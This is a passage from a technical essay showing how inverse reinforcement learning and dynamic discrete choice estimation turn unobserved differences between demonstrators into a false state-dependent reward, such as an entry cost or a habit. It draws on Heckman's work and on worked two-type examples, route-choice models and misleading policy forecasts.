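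One possible reason for the difference is that recent work experience adds less to the skills of women raising young children than to those of older women returning to work in earnest. Heckman tried to measure how much of the effect of past work comes through wages, using a larger sample of 672 women aged 25 to 65. About 49 percent came from experience raising wages, which encouraged women to work. The rest could reflect the costs of entering employment, skills in running a household, or changed tastes. This estimate assumes that wages are the only way local unemployment affects whether a woman works, which Heckman concedes is easy to challenge.

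### Types that change

The estimates were also evidence against fixed types. If the unobserved part consists of a permanent trait plus fresh noise each year, its correlation should be the same between 1968 and 1970 as between 1968 and 1969. For the older women, the estimated correlation was about 0.92 for adjacent years and 0.85 for years two apart. If the unobserved part instead drifted, with a correlation of 0.92 from one year to the next, its correlation after two years would be about 0.84, close to the estimate. The younger women's data showed a similar pattern.

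Heckman therefore rejected the model of Heckman and Willis. The formal test compared a version of that model with one that allowed both an effect of recent work and unequal correlations, so it does not show which of the two improved the fit. The reported likelihoods show that allowing unequal correlations improves the fit significantly even when neither model includes an effect of recent work (the test statistic is 9.8, against a 5 percent threshold of 6.0). Fixed types therefore fit poorly whether or not work has an effect of its own. But three years of data allow only one comparison across a two-year gap, which is too little to establish how women's circumstances change over longer periods.

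How well an analyst can correct for heterogeneity depends on whether types are fixed or drift. If circumstances drift, choices in neighboring years resemble each other more than choices far apart. An analyst who allows only for fixed types cannot explain that extra resemblance by type and may attribute it to the effect of the last choice, in which case some spurious state dependence survives the correction. Analysts can also make the opposite mistake. Heckman argues that Heckman and Willis, by leaving out the effect of past work, counted some of it as differences between women and so made them look more different than they were.

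All of these estimates assume that past choices do not affect the unobserved heterogeneity. This cannot be tested with the data, and Heckman gives a reason to doubt it. Women may spend more time learning new skills in years when they have a job, and the survey did not record that time. Two women who worked the same number of years could therefore have gained quite different skills from working. The model would count those skills as unobserved heterogeneity, even though the women acquired them by working.

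## How a false dependence on the state enters the reward

When sorting makes choice probabilities depend on the last choice, the reward that DDC or IRL infers from them also depends on it. This dependence can look like an entry cost or a taste for repetition.

### The pooled probability is a weighted average

Let $\mu(\theta)$ be the share of people of type $\theta$ and $\pi_\theta(a|s)$ the probability that such a person takes action $a$ in state $s$. In the usual model, which Chen, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026), in *Sequential Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Unobserved Heterogeneity*, set out for firms in different markets, types are fixed from the start. Rewards differ by type, but all types face the same transition probabilities. An analyst who does not see types observes only an average over the people who happen to be in each state:

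$$\pi(a|s) = \sum_\theta w(\theta|s)\,\pi_\theta(a|s), \qquad w(\theta|s) = \frac{\mu(\theta)\,d_\theta(s)}{\sum_{\theta'} \mu(\theta')\,d_{\theta'}(s)}.$$

Here $d_\theta(s)$ is the share of time that people of type $\theta$ spend in state $s$, so the weight $w(\theta|s)$ is the probability that a person found in state $s$ is of type $\theta$.

The weights depend on the state because some types are more likely than others to be in a given state. If type were independent of the state, every weight would equal the population share $\mu(\theta)$. *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models* (Bunting, 2023) uses this simpler formula to explain when the distribution of types can be recovered. But this formula cannot hold for long if people's choices affect their next state.

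Machine learning researchers use the same formula on purpose. *Information Maximizing Curriculum* (2023) describes a mixture of expert policies in which a gating function sets the weights. The weights vary with the state so that each expert can specialize in some of the states. In pooled human data, the demonstrators have already divided the states among themselves, and the analyst doesn't know how.

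The formula also separates true from spurious state dependence. For any two states $s$ and $s'$,

$$\pi(a|s) - \pi(a|s') = \sum_\theta w(\theta|s)\left[\pi_\theta(a|s) - \pi_\theta(a|s')\right] + \sum_\theta \left[w(\theta|s) - w(\theta|s')\right]\pi_\theta(a|s').$$

The first sum is the average change in behavior when the same people move from $s'$ to $s$. The second sum arises only because different people are in the two states, much like the selection term in the pooled hazard formula. In the two-type example, the first sum is zero. The weight on the 0.9 type is 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0, which gives the pooled probabilities of 0.82 and 0.18 found earlier.

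### Recovering a reward from the two-type example

Suppose an analyst fits a model of a single forward-looking person to these probabilities. The state is last period's choice, so someone who chooses 1 today will be in state 1 tomorrow. The discount factor $\beta$ is 0.9 and the shocks have scale $\sigma = 1$.

Choice probabilities do not determine all the rewards, so the analyst must fix the reward of one action, the anchor action, in advance. Here the anchor is option 0, with a reward of zero in both states. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) gives a general procedure for recovering the other rewards, which takes four steps in this case.

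Start with the value of each state. The softmax rule implies that $\log \pi(0|s) = Q(s,0) - V(s)$. Option 0 pays nothing and leads to state 0, so $Q(s,0) = 0.9\,V(0)$ whichever state the person is in. Therefore

$$V(0) = 0.9\,V(0) - \log 0.82,$$

which gives $V(0) = 1.98$.

The same rule for state 1 gives $V(1) = 0.9\,V(0) - \log 0.18 = 1.79 + 1.71 = 3.50$. State 1 seems to be worth 1.52 more than state 0.

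The long-run worth of option 1 follows from the log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of choosing it, which equal $Q(s,1) - Q(s,0)$. The log-odds are $\log(0.82/0.18) = 1.52$ after a 1 and $-1.52$ after a 0. Adding these to $Q(s,0) = 1.79$ gives $Q(1,1) = 3.30$ and $Q(0,1) = 0.27$.

Finally, subtract the part of that worth that comes from the future. Option 1 leads to state 1, whose discounted value is $0.9 \times 3.50 = 3.15$. What remains is the immediate reward of option 1:

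$$r(1,1) = 3.30 - 3.15 = 0.15, \qquad r(0,1) = 0.27 - 3.15 = -2.88.$$

The true rewards do not depend on the state, and neither type's reward is 0.15 or −2.88. For a person who always chooses option 1 with probability 0.9, the last choice has no effect, so both states have the same value. Future value therefore cancels when the options are compared, and the reward of option 1 is $\log 9$, or 2.20, after either choice. For the other type, it is −2.20 after either choice.

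### Why it looks like an entry cost

Economists can interpret such a pattern as an entry cost, even though entry is free here. In a standard model of market entry, which *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* uses as an example, a firm decides each period whether to serve a market. The entry cost is the difference between what a firm already in the market earns from serving it and what a newcomer earns. Under this interpretation, a firm already in the market earns 0.15 a period, and a newcomer pays 3.03 to enter, so it earns −2.88 in its first period. The pattern actually arises because half the firms would lose 2.20 every period by serving the market and stay out most of the time, while the other half would gain 2.20 and stay in.

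The analyst could interpret the 3.03 differently in other settings. *Sufficient Statistics for Unobserved Heterogeneity in Structural Dynamic Logit Models* (Aguirregabiria, Gu and Luo, 2018) places market entry in the same class of models as changing occupation and switching brands. The 3.03 would look like the cost of becoming a nurse if option 1 were a job in nursing, or the cost of switching to a brand of coffee if option 1 were that brand.

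The two recovered rewards differ in size because the fictitious person looks ahead. After a 0, this person usually refuses option 1 even though it leads to the more valuable state. Only a large immediate loss can explain the refusal. After a 1, the person usually chooses option 1 again, but wanting to stay in the more valuable state already explains most of that, so the analyst infers only a small immediate gain.

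### The gap does not depend on the discount factor

A different discount factor would change both rewards but not the gap between them. Write the log-odds in each state as

$$\log\frac{\pi(1|s)}{\pi(0|s)} = r(s,1) - r(s,0) + \beta\left[V(1) - V(0)\right].$$

The last term is the same in both states, because the next state depends on what the person chooses now and not on what they chose before. Aguirregabiria and colleagues prove this property for a broader class of models, in which the last choice affects the reward but time since the last change does not. Subtracting the equation for state 0 from the equation for state 1 removes the term:

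$$\left[r(1,1) - r(1,0)\right] - \left[r(0,1) - r(0,0)\right] = \log\frac{0.82}{0.18} - \log\frac{0.18}{0.82} = 3.03.$$

With option 0 anchored at zero, the left-hand side is $r(1,1) - r(0,1)$. A person who ignores the future ($\beta = 0$) would have rewards of 1.52 for staying in and −1.52 for entering. At $\beta = 0.99$, these would be about 0.02 and −3.02. Both rewards appear lower for a more patient person, but the gap between them is 3.03 at every $\beta$.

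It is also the coefficient that a dynamic logit model without types gives the previous choice. Modeling people as forward-looking therefore does not reduce the error in this example. The discount factor only affects how much of the error appears after each choice.

### The same behavior as a habit

Another analyst might not anchor an action, and instead give the reward a single feature, a bonus $h$ for repeating the last choice, whether 0 or 1. The two states are then symmetric and have the same value, so future value again cancels out of the choice. The log-odds of choosing 1 are $h$ after a 1 and $-h$ after a 0, and matching the data requires $h = 1.52$.

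The first analyst reports an entry cost of 3.03, and the second reports a habit worth 1.52. Both models reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly.

To see why, take any reward and any function $c(s)$ of the state. Add $c(s)$ to the reward of every action in state $s$, and subtract the discounted value of $c$ in the state to which the action leads:

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + c(s) - \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,a)\,c(s').$$

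Reward shaping adds an amount $c(s)$ to the reward in each state $s$ and subtracts the discounted expected value of $c$ in the next state. The long-run value of every action in state $s$ then rises by $c(s)$, so the differences between actions and the choice probabilities do not change. Conversely, as van der Laan and colleagues note, for given transition probabilities and a given discount factor, any two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ by a term of this form.

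In the example, setting $c(0) = 15.16$ and $c(1) = 13.65$ turns the entry-cost reward into the habit reward. The reward of option 1 after a 0, for instance, becomes $-2.88 + 15.16 - 0.9 \times 13.65$, which is zero apart from rounding. The reward of option 0 after a 0 becomes $15.16 - 0.9 \times 15.16 = 1.52$, which is the habit bonus.

Many other descriptions fit equally well. In the entry model of *Choosing What to Calibrate and What to Estimate in Structural Models* (2026), the data cannot determine the entry cost, the fixed cost of operating and the scrap value (what a firm receives when it leaves) together, so the analyst has to fix one of them, usually the scrap value or the fixed cost. The table gives the rewards that result from some of these choices, along with the habit bonus. The last row uses the logarithm of the choice probability as the reward, which van der Laan and colleagues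 show is always a valid description.

| What the analyst assumes | 1 after a 1 | 0 after a 1 | 1 after a 0 | 0 after a 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option 0 always earns zero | 0.15 | 0 | −2.88 | 0 |
| Firms in the market break even | 0 | −1.52 | −1.52 | 0 |
| Entry is free | −0.15 | −3.03 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Only repetition is rewarded | 1.52 | 0 | 0 | 1.52 |
| Reward is the log of the choice probability | −0.20 | −1.71 | −1.71 | −0.20 |

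In the first row, entering costs 3.03 and leaving costs nothing. In the second, entering and leaving cost 1.52 each. In the third, entering costs nothing and leaving costs 3.03, so a firm keeps operating at a loss to avoid the exit cost.

No choice of anchor can remove the false dependence. The combination of rewards that equals 3.03 in the equation above is the same in every row, because the shaping terms cancel out of it. In Aguirregabiria and colleagues' model, it is the sum of the costs of entry and exit. It must be zero whenever the reward of an option is the same after either previous choice, as it is for each real type. Every reward that fits the pooled probabilities must therefore include state dependence. The anchor affects only whether the analyst calls the dependence an entry cost, an exit cost or a habit.

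Choosing an anchor is still a substantive assumption. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous", because a wrong anchor gives wrong rewards even when the model fits perfectly and the data come from a single person. The first analyst avoided that mistake by correctly guessing that option 0 is worth zero to everyone, but still found a nonexistent entry cost.

The good fit doesn't show that the entry cost is real either. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* observes that "the unrestricted model has no empirical content", because for any choice probabilities, discount factor and anchor, exactly one reward reproduces those choice probabilities. The procedure would have fit equally well on data from people who really do face an entry cost of 3.03.

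### When the error occurs

The false dependence arises when demonstrators' types persist, their past choices affect the state, the state does not include their type, and the analyst allows the reward to vary with the state.

If everyone drew a new type each period, the last choice would carry no information about the present type. The weights would be one half in both states, and so would the pooled probability of choosing option 1. But the error can be large even when types sometimes change. Suppose one person in ten switches to the other type between periods. Of those who chose option 1 last time, 82 percent now belong to the 0.9 type, and the pooled probabilities become 0.76 and 0.24. The false entry cost falls from 3.03 to 2.26, which is still enough to make most newcomers look reluctant.

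The state must also carry information about type, and it usually does because people's choices affect it. Coffee preferences don't affect the weather, so the mix of coffee drinkers is the same on rainy days as on dry ones. A model with the weather as its state would have constant weights and find no false dependence on rain. It could still misstate the average reward, but by the same amount in any weather. If half the people choose an option with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.5, the pooled probability of 0.7 implies a reward of 0.85, although the two types' rewards average 1.10.

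People may have made the choices that sorted them before the data begin. Bunting's model allows any relationship between a person's type and their first recorded state, which matters especially for short records. A survey of people who have already settled into careers or neighborhoods starts with the types sorted, even if nobody moves during the survey.

Leaving type out of the state makes type a confounder, a hidden common cause. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) describes demonstrations this way, with a hidden variable that is constant within each demonstrator's record and influences both the states and the actions. If the analyst could add type to the state, each weight would be zero or one, and the procedure above would return 2.20 for one type and −2.20 for the other. *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity*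 (2022) warns that an analyst who allows for types but misstates how they relate to consumers' past purchases can still badly misestimate the effect of those purchases.

If type also affects how the state changes, the analyst will get the transition probabilities wrong as well. Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, fit the maximum causal entropy model to data in which a hidden context influences the actions, the rewards and the next state, and may last throughout a record. Because the context is hidden, the analyst can only estimate transition probabilities averaged over contexts, with weights that depend on both the state and the action. In medical records, for example, a treatment may seem to lead to bad outcomes because doctors gave it to patients whose unrecorded symptoms were worse. An analyst who inferred the doctors' rewards from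 such data would start with wrong estimates of what the treatments do.

Finally, the reward model must be flexible enough to represent the false dependence. If an analyst assumes that the reward of option 1 is the same in both states, the estimate will be zero, because people choose each option half the time overall. That estimate describes someone indifferent between the options, but nobody in the data is indifferent. It also predicts a probability of 0.5 in both states, where the data show 0.82 and 0.18. Most analysts would respond to this poor fit by making the reward more flexible, which would let it include the false dependence. The false dependence can also enter through a feature other than the last choice, if that feature is correlated with past choices.

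### Drivers and the roads they like

The state can also be a place rather than a past choice, if people's choices determine where they are. Route choice is a natural example that IRL researchers have studied closely. *A deep inverse reinforcement learning approach to route choice modeling* (2022) treats a trip as a sequence of decisions about which stretch of road to take next, and uses neural networks to let the reward of a road vary with its context.

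Suppose half of all drivers prefer country lanes and half prefer highways. At every junction, drivers who prefer lanes take one with probability 0.9, and drivers who prefer highways take a lane with probability 0.1. A lane leads to a rural junction with probability 0.8 and otherwise to an urban one. A highway leads to a rural junction with probability 0.2 and otherwise to an urban one.

Each driver likes lanes equally in the country and in town, but lane lovers make up 74 percent of the drivers at rural junctions and 26 percent at urban ones. As a result, 69 percent of drivers at rural junctions take a lane, compared with 31 percent at urban junctions. An analyst who sets the reward of highways to zero and the discount factor to 0.9 will estimate that a lane is worth 0.37 in the country and −1.25 in town. The analyst would naturally but mistakenly attribute this difference to country lanes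 being prettier or better kept.

The false difference is 1.62 here, smaller than 3.03, because a driver's choice only partly determines the next location. If lanes and highways were equally likely to lead to either kind of junction, the difference would disappear. On a real road network, it would also depend on the discount factor, since the places a driver can reach next depend on where the driver is now. Real drivers also choose where to live, so someone who hates highways may have bought a house far from them and will then appear in the data mainly on quiet roads.

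Evidence suggests that travelers differ in this way. *A Bayesian latent class reinforcement learning framework* (2025) fits route choices with models that divide travelers into unobserved classes, each with its own preferences. These models fit much better than models with a single class, and moving from two classes to three raised the log-likelihood from −914 to −848. Allowing travelers in each class to learn from experience improved the fit again. Differences between travelers therefore seem to explain much, but not all, of the variation in their choices, and past trips may also have a real effect. The comparison does not measure how strongly the classes sort by place, which determines the size of the false difference.

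According to Rawat and Rust, the largest published application of IRL is also to route choice. Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate a reward with 360 million parameters, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. A reward with that many parameters is flexible enough to represent drivers' tastes as properties of the roads they use. The improvement doesn't show whether this happened, because such a reward could still lead to good recommendations for the same local drivers.

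## What inverse reinforcement learning algorithms do with pooled demonstrations

The false entry cost of 3.03 came from inverting exact choice probabilities by hand. IRL algorithms start from a sample of demonstrations and search for a reward or policy that produces similar behavior. They compare different aspects of behavior, but none of the main ones compares individual people's whole histories. A single reward can therefore fit pooled demonstrations perfectly on every measure the algorithm uses.

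### What each algorithm compares

Maximum causal entropy IRL compares feature counts, the discounted totals of chosen features along a demonstration. A feature might be the length of a road, or whether a person repeats their last choice. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. As Rawat and Rust describe the algorithm, each round solves the soft Bellman equation for the current weights, computes the resulting policy's feature counts, and changes each weight in proportion to the demonstrators' count minus the policy's. The algorithm stops when the counts agree.

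Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) needs no list of features because it compares the full occupancy measure, the discounted frequency of each state–action pair. A classifier, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the demonstrators' pairs from those of a policy in training, while the policy learns to make the two harder to distinguish. If the policy succeeds completely, the two occupancy measures are equal and the discriminator gives every pair a probability of one half. As Kang points out, the discriminator then provides no information about the reward, so GAIL produces a policy but no reward.

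Adversarial IRL (AIRL) extracts a reward from the same contest by giving the discriminator a fixed structure. Its score for a move from $s$ to $s'$ is

$$g(s,a) + \beta h(s') - h(s),$$

where $g$ is the estimated reward and $h$ absorbs shaping terms. Fu, Luo and Levine, who introduced the method in 2018, proved that $g$ equals the true reward up to a constant under two conditions: transitions are deterministic, and both the true reward and $g$ depend only on the state.

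Other estimators work from a fixed set of recorded steps and fit the choice probabilities directly. IQ-Learn searches over possible $Q$ functions for one whose softmax rule predicts the recorded actions well, with a penalty on large rewards. GLADIUS, which Kang developed with Yoganarasimhan and Jain, penalizes violations of the Bellman equation instead. It minimizes the average over the data of

$$-\log \pi_Q(a|s) + \mathbf{1}\{a=a_s\}\left(r(s,a_s) + \beta E[V_Q(s')\,|\,s,a_s] - Q(s,a_s)\right)^2,$$

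where $\pi_Q$ is the softmax rule for $Q$ and $a_s$ is the anchor action. The first term determines how the actions in each state compare with one another. The second determines their overall level. With unlimited data, the result is the same reward that the four-step procedure gave for the two-type example.

These methods all add up comparisons over single steps. An analyst could cut every demonstration into steps, mark the ones that began a demonstration, shuffle them and still get the same estimate. In Kang's formal setup, the data are already a list of single steps, each with a state, an action and the next state. But a demonstrator's type is visible across their whole history, so shuffling destroys the evidence that could distinguish a lasting type from an effect of the state.

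### One policy can match the whole mixture

A policy that depends only on the current state can reproduce the occupancy measure of an entire mixed population if all types face the same transition probabilities. This can be proved by counting the people who arrive in each state.

Let $d_\theta(s,a)$ be the occupancy measure of type $\theta$, scaled to sum to one, and let $d_\theta(s)$ be its sum over actions. Let $\nu_\theta(s)$ be the distribution of that type's starting states. A person is in state $s'$ either because they started there or because they moved there, so

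$$d_\theta(s') = (1-\beta)\,\nu_\theta(s') + \beta \sum_{s,a} p(s'|s,a)\,d_\theta(s,a).$$

Now average this equation over types, weighting each by its population share $\mu(\theta)$. Since $p$ is the same for everyone, the averages $d$ and $\nu$ satisfy an equation of the same form:

$$d(s') = (1-\beta)\,\nu(s') + \beta \sum_{s,a} p(s'|s,a)\,d(s,a).$$

Define a policy by $\pi(a|s) = d(s,a)/d(s)$. This is the pooled choice probability from before, with later periods discounted. Replacing $d(s,a)$ with $d(s)\,\pi(a|s)$ gives

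$$d(s') = (1-\beta)\,\nu(s') + \beta \sum_{s} d(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,p(s'|s,a).$$

A single person who starts from $\nu$ and always follows $\pi$ has state frequencies that satisfy the same equation. Because $\beta$ is below 1, the equation has only one solution, so that person's state frequencies equal $d(s)$. Multiplying by $\pi(a|s)$ shows that the state–action frequencies match too.

In *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022) prove a more general version that covers infinite state spaces and any policy that depends on the past. One such policy draws a type at the start of each record and keeps it throughout. They knew of no earlier formal proof, but *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces* (2018) credits one to Borkar in 1988.

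Feature counts and the average return under any one reward function depend only on the occupancy measure, so they match as well. A benchmark that scores an imitator by its average return under a single known reward will therefore give the pooled policy the same score as the demonstrations.

The matching policy can depend on the discount factor and on where the records begin. In the two-type example, if sorting was complete before the records began, the pooled probabilities are 0.82 and 0.18 at any discount factor. If everyone starts in state 0, the second probability becomes 0.24 at $\beta = 0.9$, because people of the 0.9 type start there too.

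If types of demonstrator face different transition probabilities, the same algebra still holds with transition probabilities estimated from the pooled data. But an algorithm that runs its policy in a real or simulated environment may find no policy that matches the pooled demonstrations.

### What the match leaves out

The pooled policy reproduces single steps but not histories. The table compares the people in the two-type example with a simulated population in which everyone follows the pooled policy.

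| | Actual people | Pooled policy |
|---|---|---|
| Choices that are option 1 | 50% | 50% |
| Choices that differ from the previous one | 18% | 18% |
| People who make the same choice 10 times in a row | 35% | 17% |
| People who make the same choice 20 times in a row | 12% | 2% |
| People who choose option 1 four to six times in 10 periods | 1% | 33% |

The last row shows the largest error. Under the pooled policy, everyone occasionally drifts from one option to the other, so a third of the simulated people split their ten choices roughly evenly. Hardly any actual people do, because each has a strong and lasting preference. Over a long enough record, every simulated person would choose option 1 half the time, while each actual person would choose it either 90 or 10 percent of the time.

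Laroche and colleagues illustrate the same gap with a policy that repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. If it repeats the action nine times and there is no discounting, the matching policy stops with probability 0.1 at each step. Both policies last ten steps on average. The original always takes exactly ten, but the matching policy stops within two steps 19 percent of the time and continues past thirty 4 percent of the time.

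They also prove that any finite history the original policy can produce has a positive probability under the matching policy. A single record, however long, can therefore never rule out the pooled model. An analyst has to look at how common different histories are across many people, which requires knowing which steps belong to the same person.

In a post about misspecified models in IRL, Steinhardt and Evans argue that machine learning is good at predicting what analysts observe but offers less help in inferring what they don't. In the two-type example, for instance, the pooled model predicts every single-step frequency exactly, but the reward it infers is wrong for every demonstrator.

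### The reward class decides where the error goes

An algorithm can match the pooled frequencies only if its rewards are flexible enough, and rewards that depend only on the state, as the AIRL theorem requires, are not. The state is the last choice, so choosing option 1 leads to state 1 from either state. The log-odds of choosing option 1 are therefore $\beta[V(1)-V(0)]$ in both states, and the policy must choose it equally often after a 1 and after a 0. Since the demonstrators spend half their time in each state, the best match is a probability of 0.5 in both states, with the same reward in each.

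This analyst finds no false habit but treats the differences between people as noise, which makes predictions worse. The average log-likelihood per choice is −0.69 for the 50/50 policy, −0.47 for the pooled policy and −0.33 for a model given each person's type. Letting the reward depend on the last choice therefore gives 60 percent of the improvement that comes from including the types.

Each type satisfies the conditions of the AIRL theorem, so AIRL could recover either type's reward from that type's demonstrations alone. At $\beta = 0.9$, one type's reward is 2.44 higher in state 1 than in state 0, and the other's is 2.44 lower. The reward arrives one period after the choice, so a difference of 2.44 is discounted to 0.9 × 2.44 = 2.20 at the time of choice. The theorem does not apply to the pooled demonstrations, because no state-only reward produces the pooled policy.

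A state-only reward is not a general solution, because in this example it cannot represent a true habit either. The analyst would then mistake real effects of past choices for noise.

The table shows what each method finds in the two-type example with unlimited data and a discount factor of 0.9.

| Method and reward class | Policy: chance of 1 after a 1, after a 0 | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Causal entropy IRL, counting only choices of option 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | Zero for both options |
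| Causal entropy IRL, also counting repeated choices | 0.82, 0.18 | 1.52 for repeating a choice |
| GAIL | 0.82, 0.18 | None |
| AIRL, state-only reward | 0.50, 0.50 | Equal in both states |
| AIRL, reward of state and action | 0.82, 0.18 | State-dependent, but not unique |
| IQ-Learn, very small penalty | 0.82, 0.18 | 0.27 for repeating, −1.24 for switching |
| GLADIUS, option 0 anchored at zero | 0.82, 0.18 | Option 1 earns 0.15 after a 1, −2.88 after a 0 |

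The rewards that fit the pooled policy differ only by shaping terms. IQ-Learn's penalty favors the smallest of these rewards, which treat the two options alike, so its error looks like a habit. GLADIUS's error looks like an entry cost because the analyst fixed the reward for option 0.

Van der Laan and colleagues show that a normalization such as an anchor action leaves only one reward that fits the choice and transition probabilities. More demonstrations of the same kind would therefore make the estimate of the false entry cost more precise without correcting it.

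### How large applications treat types

The Google Maps route model is flexible enough to allow this error. Barnes, Abueg, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, trained it on two weeks of de-identified trips made with navigation switched on. Each state is a stretch of road, and the worldwide network has about 200 million such stretches. The model learns a separate reward for each region of the world, and drivers and two-wheeler riders have separate models, so everyone in a region who uses the same kind of vehicle shares one reward.

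Most of the 360 million parameters adjust the reward of individual stretches of road. With a neural network alone, the model's best route exactly matched the driver's on 46 percent of car trips in nine test cities. Adding these parameters raised that to 50 percent. Some of this improvement comes from real facts about roads. In Nottingham, for example, the map wrongly marked a road as private because of a gate that is never closed, and the model learned to raise that road's reward. But the share of exact matches doesn't measure how much of the improvement comes from attributing drivers' tastes to the roads they use.

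The regional rewards capture some differences between people because the analyst observes region. A reward trained in one region predicts routes less well in others, which Barnes and colleagues interpret as evidence of local preferences. Differences between the regions' roads could also contribute to this drop in accuracy. For future work, Barnes and colleagues suggest personalization, possibly with a hierarchical model in which individual rewards vary around a shared one.

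Lee, Sudhir and Wang (2026), in *Consumer Engagement with Sequential Content*, do allow for lasting types. They extended AIRL to study how readers of serialized fiction decide after each episode whether to continue. They used 15 months of reading and payment records from one platform. The state includes the story's text, and the anchor action is leaving the story, which has a reward of zero. The model sorts readers into unobserved segments, each with its own reward. Two segments, which the researchers call "Pay & Read" and "Wait & Read", account for most of the reading and nearly all the purchases.

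Fitting one reward to all these readers could have made the episode number falsely appear to affect the reward. Keen readers stay with a story longer, so those who reach episode 50 are on average keener than those who begin episode 1. An analyst using a pooled model might mistakenly conclude that later episodes are more engaging. The segments reduce this risk, although readers within a segment may still differ.

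Rawat and Rust report that Lee and colleagues' model, estimated on a control group, accurately predicted how a treatment group behaved in a field experiment. This result supports the model as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the segments contributed, since a model with one reward might also have predicted the treatment group's behavior well.

Rawat and Rust give such models little attention in their August 2026 survey. They note that people in the same observed state often choose differently, and attribute this to preference shocks. They also discuss shocks that persist over time, which they describe as burdensome to estimate, but they mention lasting differences between people only in a clause about the fiction study. They cite a 2011 paper by Babes-Vroman and colleagues on demonstrators with multiple intentions, but they cite it for its use of maximum likelihood. They do not cite Heckman's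 work on state dependence.

### Experiments with mixed demonstrators

A direct test would generate demonstrations from several types of demonstrator whose rewards do not depend on the state, fit a single reward to the pooled demonstrations, and check whether the estimated reward depends on the state. The closest experiments do not run this full test.

econirl's *AIRL-Het*, the documentation for a software implementation of the fiction model, simulates readers from two segments with known rewards. The readers can read, wait or leave in each of 61 states. The software assigned 89.5 percent of the records to the correct segment, and the estimated policies were close to the true ones, with a total variation distance of at most 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. This shows that the method can recover two rewards from mixed data when the analyst specifies the right number of segments. But the simulation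 does not fit a single reward to both segments, and econirl's comparisons between estimators use only populations with one type.

*Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) compared pooled and separate rewards on 53 demonstrations by students choosing how to work through problems in a tutoring system for probability. A method that grouped the demonstrations by their inferred rewards predicted the students' decisions better than methods that assumed one reward for everyone. Since nobody knows the students' true rewards, the comparison cannot show whether the pooled reward contained a false effect of the state. Separate rewards would also be expected to predict better if the groups differed in ways unrelated to the states they reached.

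The claim that IRL turns sorting into a state-dependent reward therefore rests on the derivation above and on econometric evidence such as Heckman's estimates for married women. The derivation is exact when data are unlimited and the reward is flexible enough. The size of the error in actual IRL applications depends on how much the demonstrators differ and how strongly they sort, and neither the route model nor the fiction study measures this.

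## What goes wrong when the mistaken reward is used

A reward that falsely depends on the state can still predict behavior well. It is misleading when someone uses it to choose a policy or to train a machine to act for people, because both can put people in states they would not have reached by their own choices.

### Forecasts

In the two-type example, the pooled model predicts that people will repeat their last choice, and it is right 82 percent of the time. Accuracy would be 90 percent if each person's type were known and 50 percent with no information. The model does well because the last choice is a good clue to type, and a clue can be useful for forecasting whether or not it causes the outcome. Forecasts over several periods are worse, as Heckman's turnover figures showed, but a shop that only needs to predict next week's purchases could use the pooled model without much harm.

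This only works while people reach each state in the same way as they did in the data.

### Policies that put people in a state

Economists often estimate rewards to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark's tax on new cars, which has long been among the highest in the world and has varied little, so past data provide little evidence about the effects of a cut. Gillingham and colleagues estimated consumers' preferences under the existing tax and used those estimates to simulate other tax policies. They found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on gas could benefit most citizens, raise revenue and reduce emissions. When a policy has never been tried, there are no past results that could reveal a mistake in the estimated reward.

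Suppose a government requires everyone in the two-type example to take option 1 for one period, hoping that they will get used to it. Everyone is then in state 1. The fitted model predicts that 82, 70 and 63 percent will choose option 1 in the next three periods, and that for every 100 people there will be a total of 89 extra choices of option 1 after the requirement ends. In fact there are no extra choices, and the share returns to 50 percent at once, because nobody's choice depends on their previous one.

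The model is wrong because the requirement breaks the link between state and type. In the data, 90 percent of the people in state 1 belong to the 0.9 type, but after the requirement only half do. In the earlier notation, the model predicts $m + \mathrm{Var}(p)/m$ for the next period, while the correct value is $m$, so it exaggerates the benefit more when people differ more.

*Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the general problem for imitators whose expert can see something they cannot. Such an imitator learns a weighted average, like the pooled choice probability. An intervention usually requires different weights, and the two averages are equal only under strong and typically unrealistic conditions.

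Governments and firms more often pay people to choose something than force them to. The table adds two such policies, each raising the reward of option 1 by 1. One is a surprise and lasts a single period, like a trial offer. The other is permanent, and people know it is. Both use the forward-looking model with a discount factor of 0.9, and the results are the same whichever action the analyst anchors.

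| Share choosing option 1 | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required once: model | 100% | 82% | 70% | 50% |
| Required once: actual | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Bonus for one period: model | 65% | 60% | 56% | 50% |
| Bonus for one period: actual | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Permanent bonus: model | 79% | 89% | 93% | 95% |
| Permanent bonus: actual | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |

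The error is largest for the permanent bonus. The fictitious person in the model has an extra reason to enter now, which is to avoid the entry cost when collecting the bonus later. As more people enter, fewer face this supposed cost, so the predicted share keeps rising. Real habits and switching costs do make long-run responses to prices differ from short-run ones, and *Dynamic demand for differentiated products with fixed-effects unobserved heterogeneity* treats them as important for evaluating taxes and subsidies for that reason. In the two-type example, however, the whole response comes in the first period.

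A firm that tried the one-period offer might not notice that the model had failed, because the offer would appear to have built a habit. Among people who took option 1 during the offer, 74 percent would choose it again in the next period, compared with 14 percent of those who did not. But the people who took it were mostly those who usually choose option 1 anyway, and the overall share choosing it would be back at 50 percent. To detect the failure, the firm would have to compare everyone who received the offer with similar people who did not.

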